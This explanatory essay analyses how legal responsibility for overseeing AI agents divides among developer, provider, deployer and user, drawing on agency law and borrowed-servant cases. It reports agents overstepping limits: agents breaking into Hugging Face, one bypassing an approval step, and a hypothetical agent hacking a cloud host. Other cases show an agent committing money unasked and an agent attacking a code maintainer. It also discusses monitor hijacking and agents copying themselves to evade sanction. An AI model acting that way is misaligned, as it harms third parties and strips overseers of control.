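# Dividing the duty to oversee AI agents among developer, deployer and user

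## The three parties and what overseeing an agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools, to reach a goal someone has given it. For example, a chatbot can suggest a restaurant, while an agent can also open the restaurant's website, fill in the booking form and pay the deposit. Most current agents combine a large language model, which chooses the next action, with ordinary software that carries it out, such as a web browser or a database connection. The person who set the task may not check on the agent until it finishes, and in the meantime it can spend money, delete files or send messages when nobody wanted it to.

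At least three parties could have watched such an agent and stopped it: the developer that trained the model, the deployer that put the agent to work, and the user who gave it the task. Lawyers and AI companies have not settled how to divide the duty of oversight among them. Overseeing an agent involves monitoring it and correcting it, and correction ranges from limiting what the agent may do beforehand to repairing the fault afterwards.

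### Developer, deployer, user

The three-party scheme goes back to *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that distinguished the model developer, the system deployer and the user. The developer trains the model and so broadly sets what the agent can do and how it tends to behave. The deployer builds and operates the system around the model. It writes the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), connects the tools and provides the user interface. The user starts a particular run and sets its goal.

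In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user who does not live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The deployer could have blocked the agent from acting without explicit approval. The user could have declined to let a system widely known to be unreliable make purchases, and even the airline could have required a human's consent before selling the ticket. Since each of them could have prevented the purchase, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues warn that in the worst case the blame falls on a party that had no reasonable way to prevent the harm. They offered their scheme as a way to sort practices and said explicitly that it was not a rule for allocating responsibility.

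Their "system deployer" both builds the agent and runs it, but often different firms do these two jobs. A later paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, separates them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published it in May 2026, based on the discussions of a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community, drawn from government, universities and industry. In the paper, a system provider builds the agent product around a model, and a deployer uses the agent for its own business. If a software firm builds a customer-service agent on another company's model and sells it to a bank, the software firm is the system provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own agent is both. The paper also lists the suppliers of tools and of agent-building platforms, but the system provider is the party that most often needs to be added to the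 original three.

These names describe roles, and one company can hold several. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant. OpenAI trains the model, hosts it and connects it to tools. An app company adds the interface, the system prompt and a template for the invitation emails. That makes OpenAI both the developer and a deployer, alongside the app company. If the app company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data), it takes on part of the developer's role. Responsibility also depends on the setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a diagnostic agent in a hospital may leave more responsibility with its user, a doctor, while the same agent in a consumer app may leave more with the app's maker.

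A recent lawsuit relies on this overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during hacking tests that OpenAI was running. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST argued that OpenAI "is both the developer and deployer" of the AI and therefore responsible. OpenAI had also set the agents their task, so no outside user was involved.

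### The tasks of oversight

Overseeing an agent begins before it starts running, when somebody has to decide which accounts it can enter, which tools it can call, and whether it can only read a file or also change and delete it. These permissions can also rule out some actions altogether. But Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent allowed to send email could persuade a person to take an action the agent is forbidden to take.

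An approval step is a point at which the agent must stop until a person permits the next action. It suits decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large payment. The person approving needs enough context to understand what will follow, and someone who faces dozens of requests an hour will soon approve them without checking properly. The agent must also be unable to bypass the step. IMDA's group heard of a real case in which an agent had fixed a software bug and needed authorisation from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval and released the fix.

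Shavit and colleagues propose that a user should always be able to shut down an agent in an orderly way, stopping either one kind of action (by withdrawing the agent's access to a bank card, say) or the whole run. The shutdown should also apply to any other agents that the first one has started.

While the agent works, a person can follow its actions on a screen, or a second AI system can read its actions and written reasoning and raise an alarm. Automatic monitoring is far faster and cheaper than human attention, but checking all of an agent's output with the model it runs on may double the cost of running the agent. A hostile text that hijacks the agent may also hijack a monitor that reads it.

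Interrupting an agent involves dealing with whatever it leaves unfinished. If someone stops an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people after it has sent two invitations, two people will expect a meeting that may never happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent should prepare a fallback in advance, in this case a script that tells the two guests what happened. They add that the system's operator or the data centre running the agent could stop it if the user cannot or will not.

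Undoing damage depends heavily on preparation. Actions that people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that needed approval. IMDA's group gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods all week while its staff check the purchases once a week. Such a company may write a right to cancel within seven days into its contracts. Review also requires logs of what the agent did and, ideally, of the reasoning it wrote down at the time. If the fault lies in the model, someone also has to retrain it, or the same mistake may recur for other users.

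Shavit and colleagues' practices, combined with IMDA's inventory of what each actor controls, give roughly this division of abilities:

| Task | Developer | System provider | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions | Trains the model to refuse some actions; restricts its uses | Chooses the tools and builds access controls | Decides which of its data the agent can read, change or delete | Sets limits in the prompt; can withhold accounts and card details |
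| Building approval steps | Trains the model to ask when unsure | Builds the feature | Decides which actions need approval, and whose | Approves or refuses; can ask for more checks in the prompt |
| Building stop controls | Trains the model to shut down on request | Builds the control | Sets procedures for its staff | Depends on the provider's design |
| Watching a run | Only if it also hosts the model | Builds the activity display; can run an automatic monitor | Monitors and periodically tests the agent | Follows the run when present |
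| Interrupting a run | Can cut off access to a model it hosts, but not to a downloaded copy | Can halt an agent it hosts | Can halt runs and withdraw permissions | Can stop the run through the provider's control |
| Undoing damage | Very little | Builds rollback and fallback procedures | Restores its own systems; cancels deals where contracts allow | Cancels or asks for refunds where possible |
| Keeping logs | Can make the model's reasoning easier to read | Builds the record of actions | Keeps records of its own use | Reads the record if the provider shows it |
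| Repairing the model | Retrains it | Only by fine-tuning; can change prompts and tools | Usually only by changing the configuration | Cannot |

Much of the user's column depends on tools that another party has to build. For example, a user cannot press a stop button that the provider left out. The developer has the most power before and after a run and may know nothing about the run itself. Many consumer products have no separate deployer, because the provider sells directly to the user.

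### Duty before harm, liability after it

A party that can oversee an agent isn't necessarily required to, and a legal obligation can arise either before or after harm occurs. A duty to supervise applies before any harm. If a statute or contract requires a firm to have someone monitor its agent, the firm breaches that duty by leaving the agent unmonitored, even if nothing goes wrong. Liability arises after harm and determines who must pay for it.

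Liability nonetheless affects behaviour before an accident happens, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and civil liability, sets out the argument that companies facing claims for careless design, testing or deployment will invest in testing and in continuing to monitor risks. Shavit and colleagues similarly want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody always has an incentive to take precautions.

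Negligence and strict liability are two of the three kinds of liability that recur in the debate. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss was not too remote, which generally means that harm of that type was foreseeable. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, although many strict liability rules still require proof of a defect. In the cheesecake case, a negligence claim against the deployer would depend on whether a reasonable firm would have required approval for purchases. Under strict liability, the deployer could owe the price of the ticket however careful it had been.

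Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because of one's relationship to them, even without being at fault. The standard example is an employer who is liable for an employee's wrong under the rule called respondeat superior. Vicarious liability fits AI agents only by analogy, since an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong.

The Hugging Face affair has already led to lawsuits that try to enforce supervision. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports LASST's allegations that OpenAI ran its tests without the filters meant to stop high-risk hacking, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. The group seeks no damages, but asks the court to bar OpenAI, and the agents it builds, from entering computer systems without authorisation. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark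 lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, that an order could push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI over harm, but his complaint is in effect about oversight. It accuses the company of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

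### California's bar on blaming the machine

Under ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a defendant can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an independent cause produced the harm. Staff of the California Legislature worried that an AI's autonomy might count as such a cause. For example, if a system misdiagnosed a patient, its developer or user could argue that the system made the decision itself.

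Air Canada had tried a similar defence after its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. In September 2025 the California Senate Rules Committee's staff found no defendant who had won with such a defence, so the bill, AB 316, was a precaution.

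Governor Gavin Newsom signed section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code into law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm, and bars that defendant from asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers the developer, a provider that alters the model, the deployer and the user.

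The section still lets a defendant present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify the point. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, calls the statute narrow and notes that it creates no strict liability. A plaintiff must still establish a ground of liability, such as negligence.

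If the cheesecake case came to a Californian court, AB 316 would bar the deployer from arguing that the agent chose the plane ticket by itself. The deployer could still argue that nobody would foresee an international flight from a request for baking supplies, that the developer's model was at fault, or that the user should have read the confirmation email. The law doesn't settle which of the three parties is liable, or for how much.

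### Alice and the midnight booking

LASST's theory is simpler than most because OpenAI held every role in the Hugging Face tests. IMDA's working group wrote a hypothetical case in which different people hold the roles.

Company Y offers the public a personal-assistant agent. It is a "computer-use" agent, meaning that it reads the screen, clicks and types much as a person would. Y built it from one company's model and another company's tool for operating a web browser, which makes Y the system provider. There is no separate deployer. In its terms of use, Y allows everyday activities such as restaurant bookings and forbids illegal ones. Y also states there that the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for what it does.

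Alice uses the agent for her daily errands. The group briefly considered also calling her a deployer, because she sets the agent's goals and limits, but generally felt that she should remain the user. She gives the agent a secure link to a document with her name, phone number and credit card details, including a payment limit. A cloud company, Z, hosts the document. Whenever she sets a new task, Alice also tells the agent to ask her permission before handling anything sensitive or taking a high-impact action, unless she has explicitly said otherwise. Her examples are making a purchase and opening sensitive data that she has not already authorised it to use.

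Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At that hour Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance, as its service agreement allows, and the agent cannot open the document with Alice's details. The agent breaks into Z's servers to get them, even though Z has taken the security measures that are standard in its industry.

The break-in keeps Z's service down for longer and costs the company money. It also makes public other documents that Z hosts, containing the personal data of people who have never dealt with Alice or Y. Thieves use some of the data to impersonate their victims, who lose money.

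The agent wrote out its reasoning before it acted. It described the break-in there as a high-impact action that it would normally have consulted Alice about. But Alice was asleep, it expected no answer from her, and the class might soon be full. Z and the people whose data leaked now want compensation.

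## How employment law assigns responsibility: the control test and respondeat superior

Suppose Alice had left the midnight booking to a human assistant, who broke into Z's servers to find her card details. Z could sue the assistant, but the assistant might have little money, so Z's lawyers would also look for an employer who has to pay. Courts have decided such claims for centuries, and legal scholars writing about AI agents often start from those decisions.

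### Respondeat superior, step by step

To make an employer pay under respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), a claimant must prove that the person who caused the harm was an employee, that the employee committed a tort, such as negligence or fraud, and that the tort fell within the scope of employment. A delivery company that hired a good driver, trained him well and checked his work is still liable if he carelessly runs over a pedestrian.

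The driver is also liable. Under section 7.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American agency law, agents are liable for their own torts. The Restatement does not bind judges, but they often follow it. The pedestrian can sue both the driver and the company, and will usually collect from the company.

Most disputes are about scope. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or something else subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they don't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Careless and even dishonest acts can therefore fall within the scope. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, gives three examples. An employer is liable when a salesperson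 lies to customers to win a sale, because talking to customers is the job. It is also liable when a worker handling a heated complaint slams down some trays and injures the customer. It is not liable when an enraged driver shoots another motorist from the company truck.

In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor turned some valves on the wall of a drydock, which flooded the dock and damaged the ship. His act did not serve his employer, the US government, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because misconduct by sailors was a foreseeable risk of running a ship. American courts still differ on whether the employee's purpose or the foreseeability of the harm should decide such cases.

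Lawyers call a minor departure from the job a "detour" and a substantial one a "frolic". The term "frolic" comes from the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which the judge told the jury that a master is not liable for a servant on "a frolic of his own". If a driver leaves his route to buy lunch and hits a cyclist, that is probably a detour, and the employer is liable. If he hits the cyclist while taking the van to the seaside for the weekend, he is on a frolic, and the cyclist can recover only from him. Courts set no fixed distance or time at which a detour becomes a frolic.

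Lawyers usually justify the rule in three ways. An employer who can direct the work can also make it safer. An employer who profits from other people's work should bear the losses that work causes. An employer also usually has more money and better insurance than the worker, and can spread the loss among customers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the legal scholar Paula Dalley for a version of the second argument, that someone "who has chosen to conduct her business through an agent" must bear the foreseeable consequences. Dalley adds that agents let a business expand, which exposes the public to more risk.

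For a human employee, all three reasons normally apply to the same employer, but for an AI agent they can apply to different parties. Alice would have benefited most directly from a place in the class. Company Y, which built her assistant, had more power than she did to make it safe, and probably has more money. The company that trained the model may be the richest, but it knew nothing about the booking.

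### The employer's own carelessness

Respondeat superior does not require anyone to supervise, since the employer is liable however well it supervised. A separate rule, section 7.05(1) of the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, comes closer to an oversight duty. It makes a principal (the person or firm for whom an agent acts) liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent".

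Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, call this "primary" liability, because the principal is at fault, and call vicarious liability "secondary". The claimant has to prove the fault, and how much supervision the principal owed depends on the context. But the principal can be liable even for acts outside the scope of employment. For example, a haulage company that keeps employing a driver it knows is violent may have to pay for the shooting that respondeat superior would not cover.

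Gabison and Xian apply the rule to AI. A person who picks an unsuitable agent without reasonable checks may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then recruits other agents for parts of the task, a claim about those choices is more likely to be for negligent supervision, because the person didn't choose the other agents but left the first one free to choose them.

With a human worker, one firm usually does everything on the Restatement's list. With an AI agent, the developer trains the model, the deployer or the user selects the product, and whoever is present supervises the run. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the parties that design, deploy and supervise agents, under which each could be at fault for its own part. But the Restatement limits this liability to foreseeable harm, so Y was not negligent in failing to guard against a break-in if it could not have foreseen one.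 Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

### The control test

Respondeat superior covers employees but generally not independent contractors. A homeowner who hires an electrician to rewire the kitchen is not normally liable if the electrician's careless work burns down the house next door. The homeowner can still be liable if they chose the electrician carelessly or if the work is unusually dangerous.

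The control test separates the two kinds of worker. It treats a worker as an employee if the hirer may direct how the work is done, not only its result. Section 220 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) defines a "servant", its word for an employee, as someone whose physical conduct in doing the work is subject to the other's "control or right to control". It then lists ten factors for courts to weigh, none of which is decisive alone:

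| Factor | Suggests an employee | Suggests an independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Control agreed between the parties | Hirer may direct the details | Hirer may specify only the result |
| Worker's occupation | Part of the hirer's organisation | A distinct occupation or business |
| Local custom for such work | Employers usually direct it | Specialists usually work unsupervised |
| Skill required | Little | Much |
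| Tools and place of work | Hirer supplies them | Worker supplies them |
| Length of the relationship | Long or open-ended | One job |
| Payment | By time | By the job |
| Hirer's regular business | Includes this work | Does not include it |
| What the parties believe | They are employer and employee | They are not |
| Hirer's status | In business | Not in business |

The words "right to control" are important. If a haulage company's contract lets it dictate a driver's route, that power suggests employment even if the company has always let him choose. Otherwise an employer could escape liability by neglecting to supervise. (A firm may still give up the right itself in order to avoid liability, a problem that belongs with the incentives each rule creates.)

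The factors give no clear answer for Alice and her assistant. Alice is not in business and Y supplied the tools, which both suggest that she hired a contractor. On the other hand, she uses the agent every day, and she has given it a standing instruction about how to work, which is to ask before any high-impact action. Local custom and the worker's own belief about the relationship hardly apply to software. Y also controls how the agent works, in more detail than Alice does, because Y chose the tools and can change them.

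If the assistant were human, it would matter a great deal whether he was an employee or a contractor. He meant to serve Alice's purposes when he broke in to get her the class, so if he were an employee, a court could well find that he acted within the scope of employment. Alice would then owe Z compensation. If he were a contractor, she would probably owe nothing.

### Yao's version for AI agents

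In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses these rules to divide liability between the user and the company that built the agent. Yao calls that company the developer, but in many products it would be the system provider. The approach draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. A court would read the log of a run to find where the agent departed from the plan the user had endorsed, then apply the rule for the equivalent situation between humans.

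When a person directs every step, as with a text editor, the AI is only a tool and ordinary product liability applies. If the person only sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who asks an agent to "arrange a speaking slot" doesn't choose whom it contacts or what terms it offers. Yao concludes that the user should not automatically be liable for those methods, and that liability should fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent's powers unconstrained.

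This comparison relies on the control the user exercised, whereas under section 220 an unused right to control also counts. Many agents let users monitor a run, require approval steps or stop the work. A user who had those powers and ignored them looks less like the electrician's customer and more like the haulage company that never set a route. Yao partly addresses this when discussing autonomous modes. If the product offers a meaningful way to review actions and the user knowingly switches it off, the user may bear part of the fault. But Yao would not let a general permission such as "send replies autonomously" excuse a product that invents and sends defamatory claims.

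When an agent replaces the user's goal with another, Yao treats it as being on a frolic. Yao's example is a scenario based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, which offers AI companions. Over many conversations with a vulnerable user, a companion drifts into encouraging self-harm, although nobody asked it to. Yao would free the user of all liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

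Yao also covers people who act on an AI's advice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and defended it after others questioned whether the decisions existed. Yao compares the lawyers to a physician who relies on a radiologist. Professionals must check the advice they receive, but more of the blame shifts to the developer if its product presented invented cases as retrieved ones and concealed the uncertainty.

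To decide between the contractor rule and the frolic rule, Yao has courts put four questions to the log about the specific step that did the harm:

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of declared sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Such a step is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or lies outside the user's ordinary environment.

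If there was a goal and the harmful step was an unauthorised means connected to it, the contractor rule applies. If there was no such connection, or the agent pursued a new final aim that it never raised with the user, the frolic rule applies. A yes to the fourth question means the agent should have stopped for approval, but does not by itself decide which rule applies.

### The Davos sponsorship

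Yao's main example comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent contacted people involved in the forum and bargained with a Swiss businessman. By the time he woke up, the agent had promised 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

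The answer to the first question is yes, since Heyneman had set a goal. The second answer is probably yes, because sponsoring an event is a known way to get access to it. The third depends on the permissions in the log, although a request for meetings hardly authorises a five-figure payment. The fourth is yes, because the agent made a large financial commitment in someone else's name without asking. If the log shows that the agent used the sponsorship to try to get Heyneman to Davos, Yao therefore applies the contractor rule, because the agent exceeded its instructions while still pursuing his goal.

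Who is at fault then depends largely on the product. If it let the agent negotiate and agree to payments without a spending cap, a limit on its authority or an approval step, the developer, the tool provider or the deployer may be liable. If Heyneman knowingly gave the agent general power to make contracts, he may share the fault.

But the organisers' claim to the 24,000 francs was contractual, and neither respondeat superior nor the contractor rule settles it. A contract made by a human agent binds the principal if the agent had authority, which includes whatever the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. Given the urgency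 and the lack of other instructions, the assistant probably had authority to choose it. Authority for a $31,000 sponsorship is much harder to infer from a request for meetings.

The organisers might still have had an argument under American law. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) point to federal and state statutes that recognise contracts formed by "electronic agents" even when no human reviewed them at the time. In their account, deciding to use the system for transactions supplies the necessary intent. Heyneman could reply that he had used it to arrange meetings and had never set it up to buy anything.

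Yao's second question can also be hard to answer. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write a blog. The operator reportedly did not review the post. Yao compares the agent to a contractor when the operator hands over the work, but considers the attack closer to a frolic. One could also describe the post as pressure on the maintainer to accept the code, which would connect it to the operator's goal.

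In Alice's case, the break-in was a means to the booking, so on Yao's test it falls under the contractor rule, along with the Davos sponsorship. The same rule applies even though the break-in was far more extreme, so the second question does not measure how serious a deviation was.

### From "not the user" to "the developer"

Both of Yao's rules reduce the user's liability and increase the developer's. The employment cases support only the reduction in the user's liability. An employer isn't liable when a driver goes on a frolic, and a customer isn't liable when a contractor is careless. The driver or contractor pays instead. The victim can't sue the driving school merely because the employer isn't liable. An AI agent has no money and is not a legal person, so if courts followed the employment rules exactly, the victim would recover nothing.

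Yao fills the gap with other arguments. In contractor cases, Yao compares the developer to someone who gave a contractor dangerous tools and put no limits on their use. In frolic cases, Yao argues that the developer is strictly liable because it made a product that could abandon the user's plan without a mandatory check. These are recognisable grounds for liability, but a claimant has to prove them separately, and showing that the user is not liable does not prove them.

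The claimant may first have to show that the agent is a product. Gervais and Nay explain that American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which largely ruled out strict liability. Some courts have recently been more willing to analyse AI systems as products, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit over a chatbot. The claimant must then show a defect. Gabison and Xian note that courts may judge a design by comparing it with existing alternatives, which makes the inquiry similar to one for ordinary negligence. American product liability generally covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, which was the only kind Heyneman suffered.

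The case against the developer depends on whether it could reasonably have built a safer agent. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for judging this. The agent would have to describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. It would also show how certain it is and where its information comes from, and check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer would keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A court could verify these features without judging whether an AI's output was "reasonable". Some coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already ask for approval before certain technical operations. Yao treats it as an open question whether they also stop at legally significant steps, such as a large payment or a factual claim about someone.

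The standard is a better basis for the developer's duty than the frolic comparison because it identifies something the developer could have done. It also separates roles that the word "developer" lumps together. A spending cap is usually the system provider's job, and the company that trained the model may have no say in it. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that users may learn to approve requests without reading them. The companies most likely to face a claim also tend to control the logs, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a party that kept poor logs.

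Other scholars consider holding AI agents themselves accountable, as the law does with human agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law needs this option. The law would first have to distinguish separate AI agents with stable goals, so that it was clear which one to hold accountable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that agents could be required to have registered capital or insurance. It calls this a "digital peculium", after the property that a Roman master allowed an enslaved person to manage. Victims could then collect compensation without proving that the developer's design was defective. But someone has to provide the money, and if that is the user or the deployer, they bear the loss again. The same paper warns that an agent under sanction might copy itself and obtain new credentials. Yao also accepts that compulsory insurance or a no-fault fund would serve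 victims better where the liable party cannot pay.

### Can software be an employee?

Some scholars think comparing AI agents to human workers is a mistake. In law, an agency relationship begins when both sides agree to it, and Desai and Riedl point out that software cannot agree to anything. Agency law also disciplines agents through penalties that do not deter software. A human agent who exceeds their authority may forfeit pay, owe damages or become personally responsible for the deal.

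Desai and Riedl would therefore use agency law to identify problems and engineering to solve them. Online shops deal with other programs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which permit only certain requests. An agent can't buy anything through an API unless the seller's system accepts the order. This limits ordinary purchases, but it has less effect on an agent that operates a website as a person would, and none on an agent that breaks in, as Alice's did.

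The duty of loyalty, which requires a human agent to put the principal's interests first, also fits AI agents poorly. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI agent can't be loyal in this sense because it follows instructions from several parties at once: the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the one that built the product and the user. The paper also argues that complete obedience to the user would not be an improvement. In its example, a homeowner wants to hide a crack in the house from buyers. A human estate agent refuses for fear of losing their licence, while a model without safeguards drafts the misleading description.

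Kolt finds problems with each of the usual ways of controlling an agent. Bonuses and fines work on people who care about money, and an AI agent may not. AI agents also often fail because they lack competence, which incentives don't fix. Monitoring is expensive when an agent works faster than people can follow, and relying on humans to check a system built to outperform them partly defeats its purpose. A second AI can monitor the first but may have the same faults. Dismissal is of limited use if shutting the agent down would be very costly or if the agent resists. Kolt also sees some advantages over human workers, since agents can record their actions automatically and researchers can run experiments on them that they couldn't run on people.

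These objections are strong against the idea that legal duties could discipline the agent itself. They are weaker against respondeat superior, which puts the cost on the employer. An employer who has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to limit its permissions, whether or not the agent fears anything. But *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that the employer may respond in the wrong way, for example by discarding logs or splitting the system among several companies. The employer may also try to make the agent safer and fail, because nobody yet knows how to make these models fully reliable.

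Gervais and Nay reply that the law can attribute an AI's conduct to a human or a company without treating the AI as a person. Courts can find intent without looking into anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he was joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay see AI systems as "non-personal agents" and would use existing rules, including respondeat superior, to attribute their actions to identifiable people and firms.

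This is a good answer to the objection that software is not a legal person. Courts would still have to extend respondeat superior, because the rule requires a tort by an employee and an AI agent can't commit one. They could do so by asking whether the same conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it. The harder problem is deciding whose agent the AI was.

*Agents Aren't Agents* treats the AI provider as the employer, while Yao treats the user as the employer. Because AI agents don't get drunk or tired and very rarely have private motives, *Agents Aren't Agents* finds it more natural to treat everything they do as within the scope of employment, which leaves the provider fully responsible. Yao relies on the frolic rule to release the user from liability. Both approaches hold the company that built the agent responsible. But a court that accepted Yao's choice of employer and the other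 paper's view of scope would hold Alice, the user, fully liable.

Instead of using the degree of control as the main test, Kolt would ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. That may well make Y responsible rather than Alice, but it doesn't decide between Y and the company that trained its model. Courts have had to choose between two possible employers before, when one firm had lent a worker to another.

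## When two employers share a worker: the borrowed-servant cases

A firm that owns a crane often hires it out with a driver. The crane firm pays the driver, but he spends the day loading another firm's ship. If he carelessly drops a load on a passer-by, his employer is liable under respondeat superior. For most of two centuries courts assumed that a worker could have only one employer at a time for this purpose, so they had to choose between the firm that lent him and the firm that borrowed him.

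Lawyers call the lender the general employer and the borrower the special employer. A worker who has passed into the borrower's service is a "borrowed servant". An AI company that lets a bank run an agent on its model is in a similar position to the crane firm, because the agent does the bank's work while the AI company keeps some control over it.

### The winchman and the whistle

The leading American case is *The Standard Oil Company v. Anderson*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1909. Anderson was working in the hold of a ship when a load of oil cases came down unexpectedly and injured him. His employer was a stevedore named Torrence, whom Standard Oil had hired to load the ship. Torrence's men did all the work except the hoisting, for which Standard Oil supplied a steam winch on its own dock and a winchman to run it. Torrence paid the company $1.50 a thousand for the hoisting.

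The winch stood about fifty feet from the hatch, and the winchman could not tell from there when to raise or lower a load. One of Torrence's men therefore stood on the deck and signalled to him with a whistle. The accident happened because the winchman lowered the load before the whistle blew. Standard Oil argued that the winchman had become Torrence's servant because he followed Torrence's signals.

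The Court held Standard Oil liable. It asked whose work the winchman was doing, which usually depends on who has the power to direct how he does it. Standard Oil had chosen him, paid him and kept the sole right to dismiss him, and there was no evidence that Torrence had taken over directing his work. Blowing the whistle, Justice Moody wrote, "was not the giving of orders, but of information". People doing separate parts of a large job have to coordinate, and a worker who follows a signal is cooperating with the person who gives it.

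The Court contrasted this with *Murray v. Currie*, an 1870 English case that also involved a careless winchman. There a shipowner had let a stevedore use the ship's crew. The stevedore chose the sailors and directed their work, so the English judges treated the winchman as the stevedore's servant. Standard Oil had instead kept control of its winchman and sold the hoisting as a service.

A worker may keep the same employer even when another company gives him detailed directions. In a Massachusetts case that the Court relied on, a haulage firm supplied a wagon and driver to an electric light company, which told the driver where to go. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then the state's chief justice, held that a jury could still find that the driver was the haulage firm's servant, because the light company was only pointing out the work that the firm had agreed to do. The Supreme Court later applied *Anderson*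 to railways, in a decision reproduced by Justia. Train crews had to obey another railway's rules while on its tracks, but they remained their own company's employees because those rules served to coordinate traffic.

A passenger who hires a carriage and driver is not normally liable for the driver's carelessness, but may be liable if the passenger "specifically directs or brings about the negligent act".

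### The crane driver and the hire contract

The Mersey Docks and Harbour Board hired out a crane and its driver to Coggins & Griffith, a firm of stevedores in Liverpool. The driver handled the crane carelessly and injured a man checking cargo. The Board paid the driver and only the Board could dismiss him, but its conditions of hire seemed to make the stevedores responsible. Lloyd's Law Reports quote the clause, under which drivers "shall be the servants of the applicants", meaning the hirers.

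In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (1946), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, nevertheless held the Board liable. The stevedores could tell the driver what to lift and where to put it, but they had no authority over how he worked the crane, and his handling of it caused the accident. Lord Uthwatt's test was whether the hirer had authority to control how the worker did the act in question, whether or not the hirer had used that authority. Viscount Simon added that a lender who wants to shift responsibility to the borrower has a heavy burden of proof.

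According to the summary by Brightmine, an employment-law service, the stevedores would have counted as the driver's employer for that purpose if the fault had lain in how they used the crane. This might apply if, for example, they had ordered him to swing a load over a crowded deck. Brightmine also says that the terms agreed between the two firms could not affect their liability to the injured man. Such terms can still decide which firm ultimately bears the cost, for instance through an indemnity, a promise by one firm to reimburse the other.

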